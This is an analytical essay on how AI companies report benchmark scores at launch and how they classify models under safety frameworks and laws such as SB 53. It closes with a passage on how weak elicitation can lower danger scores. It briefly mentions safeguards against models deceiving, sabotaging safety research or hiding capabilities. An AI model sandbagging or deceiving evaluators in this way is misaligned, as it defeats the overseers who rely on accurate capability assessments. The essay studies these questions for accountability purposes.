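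A lab that pays to bias its benchmark score gets all the benefit. Suppose each extra point on a popular benchmark brings in $9 million of sales, and tuning a model to the test costs $2 million for the first point, $4 million for the second, $6 million for the third, and so on. The lab will buy four points, spending $20 million to bring in $36 million, and stop there because the fifth would cost $10 million.

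Its rivals can make the same calculation, and buyers eventually learn to take four points off every score. After that, nobody gains from the tuning, but a lab that stopped would save $20 million and lose $36 million because it would look four points worse than it was. Economists call this signal jamming. It could explain why labs keep tuning for benchmarks even if experienced customers have stopped taking the scores at face value. Less experienced customers are still misled, and a lab with more money can inflate its scores more than the others.

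A lab can make its own test instead of tuning a model to someone else's. Baack and colleagues found that developers wholly or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks on which they tested their own models. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made itself, and it also paid for FrontierMath, an outside mathematics test it used to promote its o3 model. A lab that designs a test has some say over what counts as progress. But if outsiders have too little reason to pay for good tests, as Esposito and Zhang argue, some of those 36 might not exist without labs to build them.

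### The companies' defence

Companies can give sound reasons for most of these choices. A lab may train its model to work with its own coding tool, so running every model in one neutral harness could penalize the models least suited to it. Giving every model the same instructions can also be unfair, as PaLM's trouble with step-by-step reasoning shows. Scores on a benchmark are no longer worth publishing when every model gets 95%, and testing a new ability requires a new benchmark.

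Finding a fair comparison model can also be hard. Chan points out that companies update their models without announcing it and withdraw old ones, so a lab that wanted to test against a particular version of GPT-3.5 might be unable to.

These reasons explain why settings differ, but not why the differences should favour the company that publishes the table. If companies chose settings only on technical grounds, their own models would sometimes look worse. That happens occasionally, as when Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 showed a Google model ahead on business workflows.

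The defence is weakest when the company could easily have given a comparable figure and didn't. xAI could have added one more bar for o3-mini. Chan credits OpenAI for disclosing in its caption that GPT-4o had reasoned step by step, but the caption didn't make clear that the other models in the chart had not.

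## How far do launch claims depart from independent tests?

Outsiders can check the benchmark scores a company publishes at launch by running the same tests on the same model. Several organizations now do this routinely, often within days of a release, and their plain test scores mostly agree with the companies' own.

### A benchmark that companies report accurately

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, compared published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested itself and checked whether the two scores differed by more than chance would explain. The newest model was GPT-5, so the comparison dates from August 2025 or later.

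| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Even Meta, whose Llama 4 caused the trouble on LMArena, published a GPQA score close to Epoch's.

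But the check is not very sensitive. Epoch's own scores have a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so a company's score would have to differ by about 5 points for the difference to be significant. A lab that published the best of ten equally good versions would gain about 3 points and pass. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Of the other seven companies, six reported higher scores than Epoch measured, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. If the direction were due to chance alone, six or more of the seven would be higher about one time in 16. This is at most weak evidence of slight exaggeration.

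GPQA scores are also easy to report honestly. The model picks an answer from a list, so the harness has little effect on the score. The best models answer nearly every question correctly, which is why Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, dropped GPQA from its main index in September 2026.

Artificial Analysis also provides a newer comparison, on harder tests in which the model works as an agent. That month it ran three of the benchmarks that OpenAI had used in its launch of GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol.

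| Test | Model | OpenAI's table | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (complex work on a command line) | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 41.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 32.1% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 68% |
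| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 72% |

On the first two tests, Artificial Analysis got almost the same score for Astra as OpenAI did. It also got a lower score for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, so Astra's lead there was smaller in OpenAI's table than in the outside test. On DeepSWE, OpenAI had Astra slightly ahead of Sol, while Artificial Analysis (2026) had it four points behind. A customer who cared about the kind of work DeepSWE tests would have learned little from the launch table, though each figure may well be an honest result of its run.

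### o3 and FrontierMath

The gap was much bigger for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI presented in December 2024, four months before customers could use it. OpenAI reported that o3 solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of original problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. The next-best model had solved 2%, according to Candid.Technology. Epoch, which created the benchmark, published its own test of the released model on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, *OpenAI’s o3*, 2025). The model solved about 10%.

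OpenAI had given some warning of the gap. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing power on each problem. Headlines carried the higher figure, but a TechCrunch story reposted by BusinessGhana noted that the December results also included a lower one, which matched what Epoch later found.

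Epoch suggested three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a better harness, given the model more computing power, or run it on different questions, since its edition had 180 problems and Epoch's later one had 290. The change of questions can't explain much by itself. Ten percent of 290 is 29 problems, and even if all 29 had been among the original 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on those.

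The released model was also different. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reported OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the released version for speed. So the December score was probably real, but OpenAI got it with a model and a computing budget that ordinary customers never had.

Epoch's number is not necessarily more accurate than OpenAI's, because results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. An outside tester with less time and less knowledge of the model may well miss some of its ability. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32% when it told the model to use a Python tool, and Epoch got 11% with its own harness.

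OpenAI had not mentioned that it had paid for the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them, and has the questions and solutions for all but 50. Branford and Kraft add that the two organizations had agreed to keep the partnership quiet until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch has since accepted that it should have been more open.

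None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. Its 10% score in April is mild evidence that OpenAI didn't, because a model that had memorized most of the solutions should have scored higher. But readers in December thought FrontierMath was an independent test, and they would surely have wanted to know who owned the questions.

### Astra's 99.9%

The harness mattered even more in September 2026. OpenAI's main launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported in its opening lines that Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people.

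ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the 99.9%, and gives a second score of 62.7%. The foundation had run Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

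The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

OpenAI had explained the difference about five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's version keeps the reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which summarizes long histories instead of dropping the oldest part.

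OpenAI has good reasons to use its own harness, since it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, its products run them that way, and any developer can switch on the same two settings. ARC Prize's plain harness is also reasonable, because a minimal interface that is the same for every company allows a fair comparison, and the foundation thinks a true AGI should manage without help. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses.

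The problem is that OpenAI's table compares Astra's 99.9%, achieved in OpenAI's own harness, with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the standard harness. OpenAI discloses Astra's harness in a footnote but doesn't mention there that the other models used a different one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, and admits that TNW's own launch story had repeated the mismatched one. It also reports that Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

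OpenAI knew its harness would have helped Sol, because the July experiment was on Sol. On the benchmark's public games, the two settings had raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol would have scored about 22% on the private games if the same factor applied. ARC Prize controls the private games, so OpenAI may not have had an official score for Sol in that harness, but OpenAI could have disclosed the problem in the footnote. The published row shows a larger gain than OpenAI's own evidence supported, which is an exaggeration whatever the motive.

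It was also unnecessary, because a jump from 7.8% to 62.7% is very large. OpenAI had estimated in July that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, and ARC Prize called Astra a step change in ability.

### The numbers that moved

Several figures in the launch post changed after OpenAI published it. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies for *Fortune* in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. The last column here comes from a later version of the post.

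| Figure | First copy, 3 Sept | About 5.20 p.m. | Evening of 4 Sept | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Sol, recent ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, and recent ExploitBench is OpenAI's own test of whether a model can exploit newly discovered software flaws. Astra's Tier 4 score stayed at 97.6% throughout, but for part of the afternoon Fable 5.1's listed score was lower than in the first copy, which doubled Astra's lead.

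An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations are noisy by a few percentage points, and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised. He said the model version, harness and grading are usually still changing in the final days before a launch. He would like companies to say what changed when they revise a figure.

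Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. When Forlini asked about "benchmaxxing", re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves, they said that a company could do this quickly and that it helps with marketing. They also complained that Astra's system card gave hardly any details of the hallucination test and left out the number of questions. The number matters because a change from 4.2% to 2% on a 100-question test is about two answers, which could easily be luck. On a 5,000-question test it is 110 answers, and something about the test or the model must have been different.

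Nearly all the Tier 4 scores are multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test of 41 problems. If so, Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% was a difference of four problems, and the standard error of a score at that level is between 5 and 6 points. A handful of problems would then account for the ten-point lead doubling within an afternoon.

The pattern looks more like a muddled release than a deliberate effort to improve the numbers. A company that re-ran its tests to get better scores would presumably keep them, and most of these returned to their earlier values. Two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark rose in the revisions. But OpenAI pulled the post shortly after publishing it, gave *Fortune* two different technical explanations, and then said it couldn't disclose the reason, which it said had nothing to do with the benchmarks.

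According to a note under the table, each score is the maximum at any effort level. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. The draft that reporters saw before the launch gave the first figure, and the published version gave the second. The headline score was therefore the best of six runs, though it was only 1.3 points above the score at maximum effort.

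The ExploitBench figure is harder to defend. OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% for Sol because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and it did. But a footnote in a later version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the 5.5% as an artifact of a benchmark limit that real customers wouldn't face. Astra scored 39%, which is about seven times the 5.5% that the table gives for Sol but a little over three times the 11.5%.

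### "The world's most intelligent model"

OpenAI's launch post called Astra the world's most intelligent model, but the post's own table included results from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and Astra scored lower there (61.2) than Fable 5.1 (65.7), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5 (62.1). It was only 0.3 points ahead of its predecessor, Sol (60.9). Astra did rank first on Epoch's index, which also combines many benchmarks.

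The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its index with a harder version. Fable 5.1 still led, but Astra was now second and 4 points above Sol. Within a week the company had changed the index again, and Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied at 53, with Sol 6 points behind. Astra had not changed, but its measured gain over Sol grew from almost nothing to 6 points because Artificial Analysis had swapped some of the tests, partly to make the index harder to game. Private test material made up 20% of the index before the launch and 45% a few days later.

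A company may be ahead or behind on a respected index at launch only because of the tests the index included that week. "Most intelligent" was a claim about a ranking that was still changing. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task ($3.26 against $7.63), so OpenAI could have defended a claim about value far more easily than one about intelligence.

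OpenAI's Astra does better in the launch table as a whole. Outside the alignment tests, 26 rows include a score for at least one rival. Astra leads in 20 of them, ties in one and trails in five. But Fable 5.1, the strongest competitor, has no score in ten of the 26. Anthropic had announced updates the same week, so OpenAI may not have had time to get the figures.

OpenAI also called Astra the best model for software engineering to date. The table below this claim has six coding tests, and an Anthropic model is ahead on three. On the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, Astra has 67.0, Fable 5 has 67.2 and Opus 5 has 68.1. The table does not include Fable 5.1, which led that index with 70, according to TNW. The margins are small and Astra is a capable coder, but the table shows that OpenAI's claim was wrong, or at least far too confident.

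### The AGI era

Greg Brockman's remark at the press briefing that the world had entered the "AGI era" drew the most attention, but he hedged it more than the headlines suggested. According to The New Stack's account, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

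OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently used almost the same words. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reports that he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, agreed that it was a marketing term but doubted that it was irrelevant to OpenAI, which he thinks needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company is preparing to list on the stock market.

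Walsh also said he was very confident that an eight-year-old could do trivial things that Astra couldn't. He thinks ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a system adapts to something new, which is only one part of intelligence. ARC Prize, which created the test, said at its launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and repeated this for Astra. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Brockman's claim by. If she is right, the claim can't be disproved and is weak evidence of progress.

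OpenAI's charter defines AGI in a way that one could at least try to test, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI built GDPval, a dataset of such work with tasks from 44 occupations, but Astra's launch table has no GDPval score, and no one outside OpenAI knows why. When Artificial Analysis ran its own version, Astra scored about 45 rating points below Sol, which means that Sol would win about 56% of comparisons between them. Astra also took about half as many steps per task, which may have lowered the quality of its work. On another test of long office projects, Astra gained about 90 points. These mixed results on economically valuable work fall short of a new era.

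### What the claim meant for Microsoft

A declaration of AGI would once have had legal consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the terms through OpenAI's announcements. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and got rights to its technology until AGI arrived. According to documents reported in December 2024, the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits for early investors. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until then.

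Those terms appear to be no longer in force. OpenAI (2026) announced a new agreement on 27 April that gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the clause. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Brockman told reporters in September that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

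Judging by the public terms, the AGI claim changed nothing between OpenAI and Microsoft, which makes it easier to understand. Before April, OpenAI had something to gain from declaring AGI, Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, and a panel would have decided. An executive who said "welcome to the AGI era" then would have had to expect objections from Microsoft's lawyers. By September, the statement no longer carried that risk. Microsoft's interest may even have reversed, because as a major shareholder in OpenAI it gains if talk of AGI raises the company's value.

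### Claims about mathematics

Mathematical claims should be the easiest to check, because a proof is right or wrong, but the disputes so far have mostly been about whether a result was new.

In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post. Finding those papers was useful, and a post that claimed only that would have been accurate.

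OpenAI was more careful with Astra's launch, at least in the footnotes. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. OpenAI wrote that Astra "helped establish" a bound of 186. The post credits Stadlmann and links to the proof.

InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a column in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that mathematicians who were at first impressed by OpenAI's announcement about Astra later decided that the results were less new than they had seemed. Some accused the company of plagiarism. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, published a statement suggesting that OpenAI had used other people's work without proper credit. The column also cites hundreds of mathematicians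 who warned that the industry has a commercial incentive to exaggerate. This is a summary of an opinion piece, so it is weak evidence about who was right. The complaints concern novelty and credit, which a correct proof doesn't settle.

AI has contributed to major mathematical results since the Erdős episode, so that episode does not prove that AI companies' mathematical claims are empty. By July 2026, OpenAI's Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. In November the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with the help of AI. On 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, and a formal version has passed computer proof checkers. A company that exaggerates one claim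 may report another accurately a year later, so readers who discount every claim by the same amount will misjudge the accurate one.

### Which claims fail most often

Among checkable claims, comparisons between models seem to fail most often. A company controls the test conditions for its own model but usually takes the other model's score from elsewhere. Any mismatch in conditions therefore distorts the gap between the scores, which is what most readers want to know. The mismatch can work against the company, as it did for Astra on Terminal-Bench, but the two largest mismatches in the Astra table, on ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, both made the new model's gain look bigger.

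Scores hold up better in independent tests than other launch claims do. The main exception here is the o3 result, which was for a model not yet on sale.

Claims about what results mean have a more mixed record. Someone who knew the literature refuted the claim "unsolved" within days. Figures on the same page contradicted "best for software engineering". "AGI era" hasn't been refuted and probably can't be, so it deserves less weight than a claim that could be.

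This ranking comes from a small, unrepresentative set of cases. Journalists write about the launches that go wrong, and Epoch's comparison, the only one here that didn't start from a dispute, covers only scores on a single benchmark. Measuring how much of the average advertised gain holds up in independent tests would require a similar study of the comparisons in launch tables, with every model re-run under the same conditions.

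## When do labs understate a model, or say nothing of it?

Understatement is harder to catch than exaggeration because customers rarely complain that a model is better than advertised, and few outsiders can rerun a company's tests for dangerous abilities. The most obvious commercial reason to understate a model's abilities is to avoid rules that apply only to new or powerful models. The triggers for these rules vary considerably.

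### What a stronger description can trigger

The leading labs each have a safety policy with risk thresholds, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the policy barred it from releasing any model still rated above "medium" after safeguards, according to the *GPT-4.5 system card*. OpenAI now releases models rated High, with extra protections, and in September 2026 it released one rated Critical, the top level. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model counts as High for cyberattacks if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do that by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI writes these definitions, runs most of the tests and decides the rating.

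California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a compute threshold instead. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", including any later fine-tuning. The definition doesn't depend on ability, so a company can't escape the law by understating what its model can do. A developer that makes a new frontier model available to outsiders must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. A developer with revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside testers took part.

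The same duty applies to "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define that phrase, but each large developer has to explain in its published framework how it decides when a change is big enough. The law also lets the lab choose which earlier model to compare an update with. Suppose a lab counts a rise on its danger tests as substantial only if it is at least 5 points, and then releases five updates that each add 4 points. If it compares each update with the one before, it never has to publish a new report, though the last model scores 20 points above the one it reported on. If it compares each update with the last model it reported on, the second update triggers a report.

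SB 53 also forbids a company from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its frontier models, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The ban covers playing down a danger and, on its face, inventing one. It doesn't cover a launch post that understates a model's coding ability.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this group if its capabilities "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why they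 consider its risks acceptable. The code asks less for a "similarly safe or safer model", meaning one that the company can show to be no riskier than a model it has already assessed. For example, the company doesn't need outside evaluators for such a model. A lab therefore saves work if it can describe a new model as no more dangerous than the last, although the code sets conditions for that comparison.

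The American federal review is the hardest to describe because most of it is secret. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't specify the threshold for a covered model. The director of the National Security Agency sets it using a "classified benchmarking process" that measures hacking ability.

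The White House finished the framework in August and planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders could not say which models it covers. People briefed on the text told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, with no clear definition of the last two. By that description, a company that lets anyone download its model falls outside the framework whatever the model can do, so open release is a much more reliable way to avoid coverage than understating the model's capabilities at launch.

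The review period burdens a company inside the framework even if nothing goes wrong. Axios reported that employees would have limited access to the model during the 30 days, and that the company would have to keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it.

The government has also acted outside the framework. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner, traces the process back to April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos Preview model. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the public market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026),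 OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, after a 12-day wait. The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group that opposes this use of presidential power. Its claim that the process amounts to licensing is debatable, but the dates above don't depend on that claim.

Those events would give any lab a reason to describe its next model more modestly. But OpenAI had already shown officials what GPT-5.6 could do, so a modest launch post would hardly have helped. Most of these rules depend on computing power, test results or the government's own measurements. A company's wording matters most where the company itself decides whether a release is new, whether it is "frontier", and whether a test result crosses a threshold.

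### Four releases, described twice

Four releases from 2025 and early 2026 show companies making these classifications while telling customers something more flattering.

| Model | To customers | On safety | What the company published at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | "Our most intelligent AI model" | An "experimental" release | No model card |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | "Our largest and best model for chat yet" | "Not a frontier model", later deleted | Full system card |
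| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Better than GPT-4o "across the board" | "Not a frontier model" | No system card |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | "The most capable agentic coding model to date" | High for cyberattacks, without "definitive evidence" | Full system card |

GPT-4.5 is the best known of these cases, and probably the weakest example of understatement. In the original system card, OpenAI (2025) introduced it as the company's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet", then wrote a few pages later that it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI explained in the same passage that GPT-4.5 scored below its reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and below its deep research tool, on most tests of dangerous capabilities.

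Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that Altman also lowered expectations, warning that the model "won't crush benchmarks". Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally meant it to be GPT-5. OpenAI deleted the "not a frontier model" line within hours and gave no reason. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reported that the copy linked from the launch post no longer contained the line.

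Saying that GPT-4.5 was behind the frontier did not spare OpenAI any safety work. The company had run the tests, published the system card and rated the model medium risk, which was low enough for release under its rules. It was also charging 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, which gave it an obvious reason not to tell buyers that the model was behind the frontier. If commercial motives influenced the wording at all, they more likely explain why OpenAI deleted the statement than why it wrote it.

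OpenAI may also have decided that the sentence was just unclear. GPT-4.5 was behind on reasoning, but on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, it got 78% right against 55% for o1. By outside estimates, its training probably took more than 10^26 operations, so whatever OpenAI called it, it would probably have been a frontier model under SB 53, which California passed seven months later.

OpenAI saved itself the work of publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 by saying it was not a frontier model. It released the model to developers on 14 April 2025 and advertised major gains in coding. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, 21.4 points above GPT-4o. When TechCrunch asked about the missing card, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI wouldn't publish one because the model was not frontier. On 16 April OpenAI released o3, which scored 69.1%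 on the same test and came with a full system card.

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model was defensible if "frontier" means the best the company has. But the public got GPT-4.1 before o3, and the need for a safety report depends on a model's behavior as well as its rank. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, soon reported that, after fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o. OpenAI had told governments that system cards were a key part of its accountability, but they were voluntary at the time, and it had never promised one for every model. In May it began publishing some safety scores for its models on a web page.

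Google used a different label, "experimental", when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card on 25 March 2025. It announced the model as its most intelligent and pointed to its first place on LMArena. Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company releases experimental models in a limited way to get feedback, that it had done safety testing, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Within days, however, Google opened the experimental version to free users of the Gemini app, which seems inconsistent with a limited release. It published a short card on 16 April, about three weeks after release, and added more detail later.

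Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks but hadn't reached the critical level. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a pledge it had made at an international summit to be open about its safety testing. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. This is the clearest of the four cases of a label allowing a lab to delay disclosure, because Google marketed the model heavily throughout. It doesn't prove that Google wanted to hide the warning, since a company with that aim wouldn't have published it a few weeks later.

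SB 53 would now close most of this gap for a model above its computing threshold. The law treats a model as deployed once a developer makes it available to a third party for use. It makes an exception for people developing or testing the model, but not for a public release labeled "experimental".

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex is the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. The company said it did not have definitive evidence that the model reached this threshold, but was taking the precaution because it could not rule out that it had.

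OpenAI reviewed past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that the attackers always needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do it at scale. It chose one test for each skill and set a pass mark. A model that fails any of the tests is probably not High. A model that passes all of them might be, because the tests are easier than real attacks. For instance, the simulated networks have no defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

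On two of the tests, the new model scored about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had not rated High. The two models did equally well on professional hacking puzzles, and on CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of the CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the difference is about three runs out of 102. When the threshold for a rating falls within a gap that small, chance can determine which rating a model gets.

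A rule that requires a model to pass every test will also miss some dangerous models. Suppose a model has High ability and passes each of the three tests 80% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass all three only 51% of the time. A lab that wanted a low rating would need only one failed test, which could also happen by chance.

OpenAI's launch post called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", because its engineers had used early versions to debug the training and diagnose test results. In the system card, OpenAI rated the same model below High for AI self-improvement. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI sets that threshold at roughly the value of giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, and some help with debugging is well short of that. But a customer who read only the post and a safety official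 who read only the system card would get quite different impressions of the model.

The dispute that followed was about autonomy. OpenAI's policy calls for special safeguards when a model's hacking ability is High, to guard against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. The group said this broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

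OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the policy's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards apply only when High hacking ability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy on proxy tests, and the company's internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. The California Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

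OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. In one system card, it responded to the same kind of doubt in opposite ways, applying safeguards against hackers because it couldn't be sure they were unnecessary and omitting safeguards against the model itself because it had no proof they were needed. The company can say that it followed its indicator tests both times, which is fair if the two sets of tests are equally good. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI explained how it read its policy in the same document that depended on that reading. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and doing that before the launch would have avoided most of the argument.

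### How weak testing lowers a danger score

Scores on danger tests depend on elicitation too, but here a high number brings the company extra safeguards, delay and perhaps a government review.

The simplest choice is how many tries the model gets. If a model has the same chance of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per try and n the number of tries:

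| Chance per try | 1 try | 3 tries | 12 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 22% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 72% |
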